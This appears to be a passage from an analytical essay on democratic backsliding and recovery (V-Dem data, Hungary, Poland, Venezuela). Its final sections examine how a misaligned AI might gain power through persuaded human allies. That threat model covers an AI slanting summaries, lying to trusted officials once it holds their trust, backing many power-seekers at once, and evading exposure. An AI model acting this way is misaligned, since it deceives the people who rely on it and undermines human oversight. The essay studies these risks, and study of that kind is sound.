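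On average, checks by courts and parliament declined first, then scrutiny by the media and civil society, and finally elections and parties, with the right to vote among the very last to decline. Drawing on Juan Linz's 1978 study of how democracies collapse, Sato and colleagues had expected scrutiny by the media and civil society to decline first. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, covers 63 episodes between 1900 and 2022 and finds the same order. V-Dem recalculates its scores every year, which probably explains why the later version has fewer episodes despite covering a longer period.

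Other V-Dem publications put more emphasis on the media. The institute's brief describes media freedom and civil society as the usual first targets, and Nord and colleagues find that media censorship is the most common tactic, worsening in 32 of the 44 countries now in decline. The type of country may explain some of the difference. Sato and colleagues found that in countries with long experience of democracy, the media and civil society declined earlier and the courts later. A leader there may find it easier to pressure a broadcaster than a court that everyone is used to obeying.

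Their method also has a weakness, because it infers the order from the levels of the scores and so assumes that a 3 for courts is equivalent to a 3 for elections. If a country's courts were already weaker than its elections, and both then fell at the same speed, the courts would score lower throughout and wrongly appear to have fallen first.

Early losses of parliament's oversight of the government, its ability to investigate wrongdoing, and the election commission's independence were more typical of countries where democracy broke down than of those where it survived. The comparison includes only seven survivors, so these losses are at most a warning sign.

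If elections are the last democratic institution to fail, people who regret their choice can still vote during most of the decline. Their votes will count for less once the leader has captured the courts and the media. But an opposition that knows it has one more usable election can prepare for it, which the German opposition could not do after March 1933.

### How many years it takes

Walz's *Disruption or Erosion?* (2023) sorts 94 declines in democracies since 1900 by length, counting those of up to five years, roughly an electoral term, as short. Of the 94, 69 were short, so the median would be at most five years even if all 15 declines still under way turned out to be long. Long declines have become more common since 1989, but they haven't replaced short ones. More than half of the short declines that ended in a change of regime have happened since then.

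By Walz's count, 2 of the 66 completed short declines stopped before democracy broke down, compared with 4 of the 15 long ones. Six such cases are too few to prove much, and many of the earlier short declines were coups, which give voters no chance to respond. Still, the difference is consistent with slower conversion giving people more time to notice and act.

Elected leaders take longer than the median suggests. According to Nord and colleagues, countries in the present wave have typically taken about a decade to undergo a deep decline in democracy. Democracy can break down sooner, and by their classification it did so in Benin three years after Patrice Talon's election in 2016, in Mexico six years after Andrés Manuel López Obrador's in 2018, and in Hungary eight years after Orbán's in 2010. Mexico's government rejects such descriptions and argues that letting citizens elect judges has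 made the country more democratic. Nord and colleagues place Mexico close enough to the line that it could still be a democracy.

Converting popularity into control in three to eight years is quick in the sense that it fits within two terms, but the leader will usually face the voters at least once before finishing. Leaders can finish before the next election if they start with a supermajority or are willing to break the law.

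The United States is the most disputed recent case. Nord and colleagues report that its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which covers checks on the government as well as electoral democracy, has fallen by 0.22 since 2023. They count only six countries with a larger one-year fall since 2000, five after military coups and one, Tunisia, after a self-coup. President Trump and his supporters reject this assessment, arguing that he is using the powers the constitution gives an elected president to do what he promised voters. Nord and colleagues also find that American elections have remained largely unaffected, and they still class the country as a democracy. The fall therefore reflects experts' judgement that checks on a president can weaken quickly, but it does not show that voters have lost the means to remove his party from power.

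Self-coups are the fastest route. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combines eight datasets with Goldsmith's own research to list 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, about two a year worldwide. The eight datasets differ widely, partly because researchers define the term differently. Goldsmith's definition excludes slow and legal methods like Orbán's. His list covers national leaders generally, so it doesn't show how many popular leaders turned on the voters.

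The measured success rate of self-coups also depends on which leaders are counted. Only three of the nine attempts that Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared succeeded, which fits poorly with Chin and Wright's claim that self-coups succeed far more often than ordinary coups. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, but counts that include dictators should show more success than elected presidents can expect, because a dictator who closes a powerless parliament already commands the army.

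### Whether the experts have become harsher

Most of these numbers depend on the judgement of V-Dem's experts. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng (2024) compared such judgements with things anyone can count, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. They think the simplest explanation for the falling scores is that the experts have become harsher, perhaps because there is so much talk of the death of democracy. They accept that leaders might instead be undermining democracy in subtle ways that only experts can detect, but argue that the existing evidence doesn't establish this.

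V-Dem researchers replied that Little and Meng's indicators leave out much of what makes a country democratic, and that they found no sign of experts growing more pessimistic over time. The first point is persuasive for the cases most relevant here, because a count of election defeats would barely reflect Fidesz's rewriting of the Hungarian election law or El Salvador's replacement of its constitutional judges.

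If Little and Meng are right, some of the declines since 1994 didn't happen, the share of democracies that entered one is below 46 per cent, and conversion is even rarer than the estimates above. That would further weaken the claim that elected leaders usually convert popularity into control. Their criticism bears less directly on the finding that most declines end in breakdown, but the share that do has also changed between studies. Boese and colleagues found 19 survivors among 84 completed episodes in 2021. A year later, Sato and colleagues found 7 among 69. The institute's brief, with data to 2023, counts 9 survivors since 1900. The share that broke down rose from 77 to about 90 per cent in a few years, mostly because of revisions to the data and the coding. V-Dem also reports uncertainty about which countries count as democracies. Nord and colleagues put the number in 2025 at 87 but say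 that it could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

Hungary offers evidence for both sides. A count of election defeats treats Orbán's four consecutive victories the same as Merkel's, while V-Dem's experts distinguished them. But Hungarians voted Orbán out in April 2026, eight years after V-Dem stopped classifying the country as a democracy.

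## Whether captured institutions can be won back

Premise 3 is that converting influence into control makes power much harder to take back. How much harder depends on how likely the control is to end, how long that would take, and how much people would have to sacrifice. A government can be hard to remove by one of these measures and easy by another. For example, one government may be nearly certain to fall, but only when its leader dies of old age, while another could fall next week if enough people were willing to risk being shot.

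The answer also depends on whether success means removing a leader or winning back the institutions he captured. Hungarians voted Viktor Orbán out in April 2026, sixteen years after electing him, but by December his successors had not finished recovering the courts, broadcasters and constitution he had reshaped.

### Hungary after 12 April 2026

Péter Magyar belonged to Orbán's political establishment until he turned against it, then built the Tisza party into a national movement in barely two years. He held rallies in town squares across the country and campaigned against corruption, falling living standards and failing public services. On 12 April Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, and Orbán's Fidesz won 52. The Irish Times reports that few Hungarians had expected Orbán to give up power without a fight, but he conceded at once and did not take up his seat.

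Magyar took office on 9 May. In June his two-thirds majority amended the constitution to limit prime ministers to eight years, counting terms served since 1990. Orbán has served twenty, so in practice he can't return as prime minister, as *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, notes.

Tisza also wanted to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had elected in 2024. The office is largely ceremonial, but the president can send bills back to parliament or refer them to the Constitutional Court. Sulyok refused to resign, so on 13 July parliament passed another amendment, which ended his term. He signed it with reservations, hours before the legal deadline, according to Népszava's *Az Európai Bizottság figyeli Magyarország tevékenységét a jogállamiság helyreállítására*. In August parliament elected András Baka to replace him by 140 votes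 to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the vote. Orbán's government had removed Baka as chief justice in 2011, three years before his term ended, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that this had violated his rights (AP, 2026).

On 7 July the main public television channel, M1, and the radio station Kossuth stopped their news programmes. M1 showed a black screen with an apology for years of lies. The news returned to M1 on 20 August and to Kossuth four days later. According to ERR's *Ungari televisioon lõpetas sõltumatuse taastamiseks tehtud eetripausi*, an Estonian report drawing on the news agency AFP, the first bulletin included opposition voices, but most of the staff had not changed. The government-appointed interim managers chose a head of news who had worked for media owned by Orbán's circle. Magyar joined in criticising the choice, and the broadcaster cancelled the appointment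 the next day, which led to complaints that the government was still interfering.

Scheppele (2026) foresaw this difficulty in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* A new leader has no spare government or judiciary to bring in, so he has to work with the people his predecessor left.

Tisza has made progress all the same. It has closed an office that Fidesz set up to pressure civil society groups, and created an agency to recover stolen public money. ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*, a Czech review of the government's first six months, reports that it has also dissolved sixteen foundations, returning assets with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints to direct state control. In December Magyar published a bill on how to draft a new constitution, a process he expects to take at least a year. He also wants a new election law before the next parliamentary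 election, according to Fakti.bg's *Péter Magyar launches process for a new constitution of Hungary* (2026).

### Why the two-thirds rule mattered

Tisza needed only a simple majority to form a government, but it needed two-thirds of the 199 seats, or 133, to win back the institutions Fidesz had captured. It won 141. With 132, it could still have governed and passed ordinary laws, but President Sulyok could have stayed until 2029 and kept sending bills to a court whose judges Fidesz had chosen. The cardinal laws and the long terms of office that Fidesz had created would also have remained.

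In 2013 Fidesz barred the Constitutional Court from judging the content of constitutional amendments. This protected Fidesz's own changes, but any later two-thirds majority could use the same rule. The ban also kept the court from ruling on whether parliament was entitled to end the president's term. Fidesz's election law favours the largest party, which in 2026 was Tisza.

All this mattered only because officials counted the votes honestly and the loser left. Apart from that, Hungary does badly on two of the three measures. After Orbán took power, his opponents needed sixteen years and four elections to remove him. Voting demanded little of them, but the long delay was expensive. The Hungarian economist István János Tóth estimates that Orbán's associates may have skimmed €3.2 billion to €5.5 billion from EU-funded contracts between 2011 and 2023, and the EU withheld more than €16 billion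 from the country over rule-of-law concerns.

### Repair by the same methods

Fidesz complains that Tisza is doing what it accuses Fidesz of doing. Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026) summarises a Fidesz document which says that the July amendment also ended the terms of five constitutional judges. Balázs Hidvéghi, a Fidesz deputy, says in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026) that parliament removed them with a new age limit and, in one case, by counting a judge's twelve years as a member of parliament against him. He argues that Sulyok had broken no law and that the government, having no grounds to impeach him, changed the constitution instead.

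Tisza's methods closely resemble Fidesz's. Fidesz cut short Baka's term in 2011 and lowered the retirement age in 2012 to clear out judges. Baka is now president because Tisza cut short Sulyok's term. The amendment also limits members of parliament to twelve years, counting past service, from the 2030 election. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), an article in Magyar Nemzet, a daily hostile to the government, reports that the limit will affect about half of the opposition's deputies and none of Tisza's. Any new party's deputies would escape such a rule for a while, but Tisza's leaders knew that when they wrote it.

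Magyar's changes also differ from Orbán's. The Hungarian judges and officials whom Fidesz replaced after 2010 had not all come from one party, whereas Fidesz alone had chosen Sulyok. The eight-year limit will apply to Magyar too. He has invited the opposition to help draft the new constitution, but its role would be weak. Opposition groups in parliament would name six members of a 40-member advisory council and the governing party ten, but the government would write the text. Magyar also wants to stop each new two-thirds majority from changing the constitution at will. That will protect the other parties from him if they accept the constitution, but if they don't, it will make it harder for them to change a text they never agreed to, which was the objection to Orbán's constitution in 2011.

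Zsuzsanna Szelényi writes in Social Europe that Magyar faces a trilemma because he has to reverse the damage quickly, prevent a populist comeback and respect constitutional norms at the same time. In May, long before he lost his post, Sulyok asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, to assess his case. Sereg reported in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026) that the body, whose opinions are not binding, planned to discuss the case on 11 and 12 December. The European Commission says it will judge the amendment in the context of the whole reform. The political scientist Daniel Hegedüs told The Irish Times that little now constrains Magyar except public opinion, his own popularity and perhaps the EU. Orbán faced similarly few constraints in 2010.

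### Poland without a supermajority

In Poland the Law and Justice party (PiS) governed from 2015 to 2023. It packed the Constitutional Tribunal by refusing to recognise judges whom the previous parliament had chosen and appointing its own, and it let a minister hire and dismiss the heads of public television and radio. It lost its majority in October 2023, and two months later Donald Tusk became prime minister at the head of a coalition with 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. With every member voting, the coalition was 28 votes short of the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto.

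When Tusk's government passed two bills to reform the Tribunal, President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, tried to stop them using his veto power and the Tribunal's own authority (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr 2025, *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*). In June 2025 voters elected another PiS-backed president, Karol Nawrocki. His term runs until 2030, well past the next parliamentary election, so he could outlast the government he is obstructing.

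Tusk's government did try a short cut with the media. In December 2023 the culture minister used his powers as shareholder to replace the managers of public television and took its news channel off the air. Duda vetoed money for the broadcasters, and the minister put them into liquidation, which let him keep control. Some lawyers who had fought PiS also criticised these moves. A government without a supermajority can therefore face the same choice between speed and legality that Magyar faces, but with fewer legal ways to act quickly.

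Researchers disagree about whether Poland has recovered. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, count it as one of only four countries to regain their original quality of democracy, out of 25 that declined under elected governments since 1990. Poland's recovery and two of the others are less than five years old. Scheppele says Poland is still oscillating between autocracy and democracy. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Poles can again vote, publish and protest much as they could before, but a court that PiS packed can still obstruct the government they elected.

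### How often broken democracies recover

Poland and Hungary are two cases, and others ended less well. V-Dem researchers have counted U-turns, in which renewed democratization closely follows an autocratization episode. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts 98 between 1900 and 2022. It includes only recoveries that started within five years of the end of the decline, since a later one probably has little to do with that decline. It leaves out Ghana's return towards democracy in 1992, for instance, because the officer who took power there in 1981 had ruled largely unopposed for a decade. Marina Nord's later figures, which run to 2023, give 102 U-turns in 198 autocratization episodes, or 52 per cent.

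Many of those episodes took place in countries that were never democracies. Scheppele reports that 45 of the 102 U-turns began in democracies, that democracy broke down in 39 of these, and that 33 of the 39 countries became democracies again. That 85 per cent rate overstates the chance of recovering from a breakdown, because the count leaves out every country that didn't turn around.

According to a V-Dem policy brief, democracy returned through a U-turn in 54 per cent of the cases in which it had broken down in the last thirty years. These recoveries followed 42 per cent of all declines that began in democracies. The chance of eventual recovery is probably higher, because some recent breakdowns may still be reversed and slow recoveries like Ghana's don't count as U-turns. U-turns came on average within five years of the start of the decline, but Hungarians waited more than three times as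 long.

Bianchi and colleagues reply that the recoveries don't last. They looked at countries that had returned to democracy after an authoritarian episode, 19 before 1994 and 21 after, and checked whether each kept its regained level of democracy for at least five years. About 82 per cent of the earlier group did, compared with only two countries in the later group, Mali and Malawi, and both of those had stopped being democracies by the sixth year. The essay gives the later rate as 10.5 per cent, which is two out of 19, so it apparently leaves out two of the 21 cases. With so few cases the true rate could be several times higher, though it would still be far below the earlier one.

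If both sets of figures are roughly right, they imply the following for 100 declines that begin in democracies today:

| Stage | Countries remaining |
|---|---|
| Decline begins | 100 |
| Democracy breaks down | 78 |
| Democracy returns in a U-turn | 42 |
| The regained level lasts five years | 4 |

The 78 comes from dividing the brief's two percentages (0.42 / 0.54). The last row is the least reliable because it applies one group's survival rate to another group's recoveries.

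The earlier recoveries, which include the Netherlands after the German occupation and countries where soldiers returned to barracks, also differ in kind from the later ones. An elected leader who has spent years appointing judges and rewriting laws leaves more to undo. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena defeated President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015, but Rajapaksa's loyalists stayed in many of the institutions Sirisena had promised to reform. In 2018 Sirisena caused a constitutional crisis by replacing his prime minister with Rajapaksa, and a year later Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency. Successors can also be tempted by the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, who had been jailed by Zambia's previous government, decriminalised criticism of the president after winning in 2021, but his government has since stopped opposition parties from organising.

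These relapses are weaker evidence for premise 3 than they look. If Zambians voted out one president who abused his powers and then got another, they had still removed the first. They couldn't stop the next leader from starting again, with some of the work already done for him. The 54 per cent is therefore direct evidence of how reversible conversion is, while the 90 per cent failure rate has more to do with how often it happens again.

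### Captured courts and loyal soldiers

What the police and army did may explain much of why some countries recover and others don't, but none of these counts includes it. Orbán's courts and media made him harder to defeat, but they didn't stop people from voting or officials from counting the votes. Police or soldiers willing to act against the voters could have stopped both. European Democracy Hub likewise lists a professional military that upholds the law as one of the things successful resistance depends on.

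Some Hungarian enforcers may have been willing to do political work. Five weeks before the election, counter-terrorism police seized a shipment of cash and gold on its way from Austria to Ukraine. The raid was allegedly a ruse to make Ukraine look corrupt and threatening, which was one of Fidesz's campaign themes. Prosecutors have questioned the unit's former head as a suspect, and Orbán called the former head's dismissal the start of a political purge. Even if the allegation is true, staging a raid during a campaign is much less extreme than keeping a defeated prime minister in office.

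In Venezuela the enforcers did go that far. On 28 July 2024 President Nicolás Maduro, Hugo Chávez's successor, stood for a third term against Edmundo González, a retired diplomat. The opposition had organised thousands of volunteers to collect copies of the tallies that voting machines print at each polling station. It published tallies from more than 80 per cent of the machines, which gave González about 67 per cent of the vote and Maduro about 30. The government-controlled electoral council declared that Maduro had won with 51 per cent and never published results by polling station. The Carter Center, an American organisation that had sent observers at the council's invitation, said the election could not be considered democratic.

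Venezuelans had changed their minds and knew that others had too, since anyone could look up the tallies online. They had also been able to vote against the government, but it overrode the result by force. Protests broke out the next day. The defence minister declared that the armed forces were loyal to Maduro, the security forces arrested about 2,000 people, and some two dozen people died. In August the supreme court, which Chávez had enlarged in 2004, certified Maduro's victory. A judge ordered González's arrest, he fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began his new term on 10 January 2025.

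Orbán left after losing an election and Maduro stayed. What their commanders stood to lose explains this better than the size of the defeat, since by the opposition's tallies Maduro lost by more than two to one. Chávez had purged the army after the 2002 coup, and he and Maduro put generals in charge of ministries, the state oil company and food supplies. Several faced criminal charges in the United States. A general in that position would lose far more than his post if the government changed, so he has reason to obey even if he knows how the country voted.

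| | Hungary, 2026 | Poland, 2023 | Venezuela, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in power before the defeat | 16 | 8 | 25 |
| Time from the vote to a new government | 27 days | about 2 months | none took office |
| Main obstacle afterwards | finding new staff, doubts about legality | the president's veto and the Tribunal | the army and police |
| Price of trying to remove the ruler | a long campaign against hostile media | much the same, over a shorter time | about two dozen dead, 2,000 arrested, the winner in exile |

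Venezuela also complicates the distinction between captured courts and loyal soldiers. In December 2015 the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, a two-thirds majority like the one Tisza used. Within weeks the supreme court suspended three of its deputies, which removed that majority, and then annulled what the assembly did. In 2017 an assembly made up of Maduro's supporters took over its lawmaking. No soldiers had to enter the chamber. A captured court can therefore close a channel as well, provided that the people with guns obey its rulings rather than the deputies.

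In Serbia, by contrast, most of the police stood aside when a huge crowd stormed the parliament in Belgrade on 5 October 2000. Slobodan Milošević, who had refused to accept that he had lost the presidential election in September, conceded the next day. His media and electoral commission had been as loyal to him as Maduro's were.

Maduro stayed in power for another year. On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas, seized him and flew him to New York to stand trial. The Venezuelans who voted against him had been unable to remove him. The armed forces recognised his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as acting president instead of González.

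## What persuaded people could do for a misaligned AI

Every leader in the cases so far could hold the office he was trying to keep. Hungary's parliament could elect Viktor Orbán, and Venezuelan generals could take orders from Nicolás Maduro. An AI system can't hold such an office, so premise 4 can be true only if the system works through people who can.

*Synthetic political actors* lists several campaigns in which a person stood for election as a chatbot's legal proxy, and most did badly. The man who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on behalf of a chatbot called VIC got 327 votes in 2024. AI Steve came last of eight candidates for a British parliamentary seat, with 179 votes. Takahiro Anno, an engineer who used an AI version of himself to answer voters' questions, did better, finishing fifth of 56 candidates for governor of Tokyo in 2024. His party, Team Mirai, won 11 seats in Japan's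 House of Representatives in 2026 with about 3.8 million votes. But its deputies can stop using AI whenever they like, and people who held office for a misaligned AI could drop it in the same way.

### Three kinds of ally

What allies believe about whom they are serving affects what they would do if they learned the truth.

Some persuaded people would know that they served an AI. They might think it would govern better than politicians, feel attached to it, or trust its promises. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which 25 per cent favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Agreeing with a survey question is far from breaking the law for an AI, but it suggests that some people might openly support AI rule. Revealing that an AI was behind the cause wouldn't shock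 these supporters, because they would already know. They might leave if they found that it had misdescribed its aims, but by then they might have committed crimes for it, which would give them the same reason to stay as Maduro's generals.

Other allies would think they served a human leader or a cause. A party worker might follow a popular politician without knowing that an AI set his strategy and that he had long ago stopped questioning it. If she found out, she would realize she had been deceived about who was in charge. Many followers would probably stay anyway. Like the people in Krishnarajan's surveys who excused their own side, they could dismiss the evidence as a smear or say that every politician uses AI. The politician's own reaction might matter more. If he felt betrayed and broke with the AI, most of his followers would go with him, so the AI would have to keep him convinced to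 keep its hold on thousands of people.

The remaining allies would follow the AI's advice without being loyal to it. One might be a civil servant who has an assistant summarise the applications for a senior post. If she learns that it has been slanting the summaries, she can stop using it that afternoon. She is therefore the easiest ally to lose, but she may be the last to notice anything wrong, because each decision feels like her own. Even after she finds out, the people she appointed stay in their posts until someone removes them, and they may have done nothing wrong.

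### What the experiments measured

Experiments on AI persuasion have mostly tested whether a short conversation changes opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) reports the hardest test so far, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

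The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
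|---|---|---|
| 132 survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as much as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. An advantage based on volume may shrink in meetings and phone calls, where ministers and commanders make many decisions, but the researchers did not test speech.

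In their fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. The difference between the AI and the canvassers, 14.7 pence, was 10.8 pence in the June version, and Clark reported that earlier figure in *Import AI 462*.

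Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI systems talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. They counted only people who went to a separate page and signed with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI seeking allies might therefore do better to find people who already agree with it than to convert those who don't.

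Researchers have also tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises experiments in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Most Americans had presumably made up their minds about Trump long before, which may explain much of why the American effects were smaller. NTV's large effect in Russia in 1999 was likewise to reduce votes for a party only a few months old.

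A shift of a few points on such a scale does not necessarily change a vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. It quotes the political scientist Lisa Argyle, who says they made people feel warmer towards the other candidate without changing their view of the one they already supported. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one respondent in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported changing how they intended to vote. Shares like these could decide a close election if a campaign could get enough voters to sit and talk with a chatbot, but Rand calls that a high bar, and the researchers paid their participants.

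### How long the effects last

The effect of a single conversation on people's opinions fades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. When they contacted people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, about a third remained after a month in the American voter experiment.

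The longest follow-up comes from the debater study. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and those who had talked to an AI no longer gave detectably more.

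This supports premise 1, since most of the influence lapsed without anyone withdrawing it, as Machiavelli would have expected. But each participant in the charity experiment had only one conversation with the persuader. An AI system could talk to the same people every day, without having to gather a crowd as a friar did to renew its faith, and many people already consult one that often. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain an opinion, strengthen it or make people tired of hearing it.

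Persuasiveness may increase only slowly as models get larger. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that training with ten times as much computing power makes a model about 1.6 points more persuasive, and that training it specifically to persuade adds more. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

### What nobody has tested

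None of these experiments involved trying to recruit an official, a police officer or a soldier. The participants were ordinary adults talking to strangers. They risked at most a few pounds or an email address, and no one could have lost a job or gone to prison for agreeing.

If a president orders a colonel to close parliament, the colonel risks far more, and he decides mainly by what he expects other officers to do. A persuasive conversation may change what he thinks of the president, but the experiments don't show whether it would change that expectation.

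In a 2026 test, an AI agent pressed the maintainer of a real software project, who refused to comply. One refusal is weak evidence of what others would do, especially people who had worked with the agent for years and trusted it.

None of these experiments measured loyalty after discovery either. The closest evidence is mixed and concerns people who know from the start what they are dealing with. Participants in the voter experiments knew they were talking to an AI, but it still persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning helped when some participants read it before an AI tried to change their minds. In one of its experiments, another group also learned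 what the AI in their conversation was trying to achieve. That resembles discovery, except that it came before the AI had earned any trust. A person who has relied on an adviser for two years has more reason to explain away an accusation against it.

### Trust earned by useful advice

Some writers on AI risk expect misaligned systems to persuade people without much eloquence. In their account, officials use AI to summarise documents, draft letters and weigh options. The advice is usually good, and ignoring it sometimes leads to problems, such as a budget overrun the system had predicted, so an official learns to listen to it. One day the system tells her something false that she can't easily check, such as that a colleague is working against her. She has no particular reason to doubt this more than the hundreds of surprising but true things it has told her.

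A good record does little to protect her against such a lie. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is misaligned and will deceive her only when it matters most. It then gives her 500 pieces of good advice. Both an honest system and the deceptive one would do this, so she should still put the chance at 10 per cent. She will feel safer than she should because the record does rule out a system that is incompetent or lies often.

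The argument also holds that she will struggle to get a second opinion. The system summarises her correspondence, her staff use it to write their briefings, and a think tank may have used it for the report on her desk. If she asks three people whether the claim is true, all three answers may come from the system. She could refuse to rely on it, but then she would work more slowly than rivals who use it.

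Officials already pass on AI output without checking it. In 2025, police in the English Midlands supported banning visiting Israeli fans from a football match in Birmingham, partly on the evidence of an earlier match that an AI tool had invented. The tool wasn't pursuing any goal of its own. Other people did check, and the police chief left his post a few weeks into 2026. The invention was easy to expose because anyone can look up whether a match took place, but a slanted judgement about which of two candidates would make a better police chief is much harder to catch.

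One reply is that advisers rarely rule the people they advise. Technical experts have always misled governments to some degree, often sincerely, by exaggerating the dangers in their own field. Ministers know this, and they hear from several experts who disagree. Advisers who rely only on persuasion also lose their power when the ruler stops listening. In Peru, Vladimiro Montesinos became far more powerful than most advisers, but he controlled an intelligence service and had money for bribes, and he still fell with Fujimori's government.

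Defenders of the argument answer that a human adviser can talk to only a few people and leaves the minister to do most of the thinking herself. A single AI system could advise the minister, her staff, her opponents and the journalists who write about all of them. If the questions also became too complicated for anyone to follow without its help, she would be deciding whether to trust it rather than weighing its advice. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether officials will keep some way to check the system's advice without relying on the system itself. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned systems might influence the people who audit them, a case where independent checks matter especially.

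In the debater study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which gives the argument some support. But the most worrying versions of the argument assume systems that outperform people at every task that can be done remotely, and it is less clear that officials would defer so completely to weaker ones. Developers will probably also limit what their systems say about the most sensitive questions, such as whether AI is dangerous, though how well that works depends on whether a misaligned system follows the limits.

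### Modest persuasion and well-chosen people

Another argument is historical. Lenin and Hitler won supporters by ordinary human means, and both came to command whole states. An AI only slightly better at persuasion than the best human politicians would therefore be persuasive enough to do the same, provided that it worked through ambitious people and supported whichever of them made progress. It might not have to lead them, because people who are dissatisfied for different reasons and wouldn't normally trust each other might cooperate if they all trusted the same AI.

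A misaligned AI could support many people seeking power, so it could succeed even if most of them failed. Leaders such as Lenin and Hitler needed luck. Lenin needed a war that broke the Russian army, and Hitler needed mass unemployment and conservatives who helped him into office. Most people with similar ambitions fail, and a decline that ends in the breakdown of democracy begins in fewer than one in ten terms of elected government. But if an AI supported 100 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent.

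Secrecy gets harder as an AI relies on more people. If each of 100 people had a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that none of them did would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the chances would not really be independent, but the AI would still gain extra opportunities only by accepting more risk. Exposure wouldn't necessarily end the attempt, since allies who knew they served an AI might carry on and followers of a human leader might not believe the story. But it would warn everyone else, and in most countries the authorities could still shut the system down.

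Sponsors also tend to lose control of the leaders they promote. The conservatives who made Hitler chancellor lost their influence within eighteen months. An AI that helped a politician into power would keep its influence over him only if he still needed its help after winning, or if it controlled machines that did the work of his enforcers.

### Whether societies and rivals would push back

People notice strange things and adapt, whereas flawed software stays vulnerable until someone repairs it. They could learn to distrust unsolicited messages, ask for proof that a correspondent is human, or keep AI out of certain decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten their checks on who is using them, which would keep even a very persuasive AI from reaching many of its intended targets. People also have limited attention. The AI researcher Jillian Fisher told Science News that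 in her research, people who knew more about how AI systems work were less easily persuaded by them.

Such reactions protect people only if they come in time. Florence turned on Savonarola in a day, but only after he had failed in public. An assistant that gives good advice for years has no public failure to set off a reaction, and people who benefit from it will resist restrictions on it. A society that learns from experience reduces N, the time it needs to notice a mistake, but it may need to make a few mistakes first.

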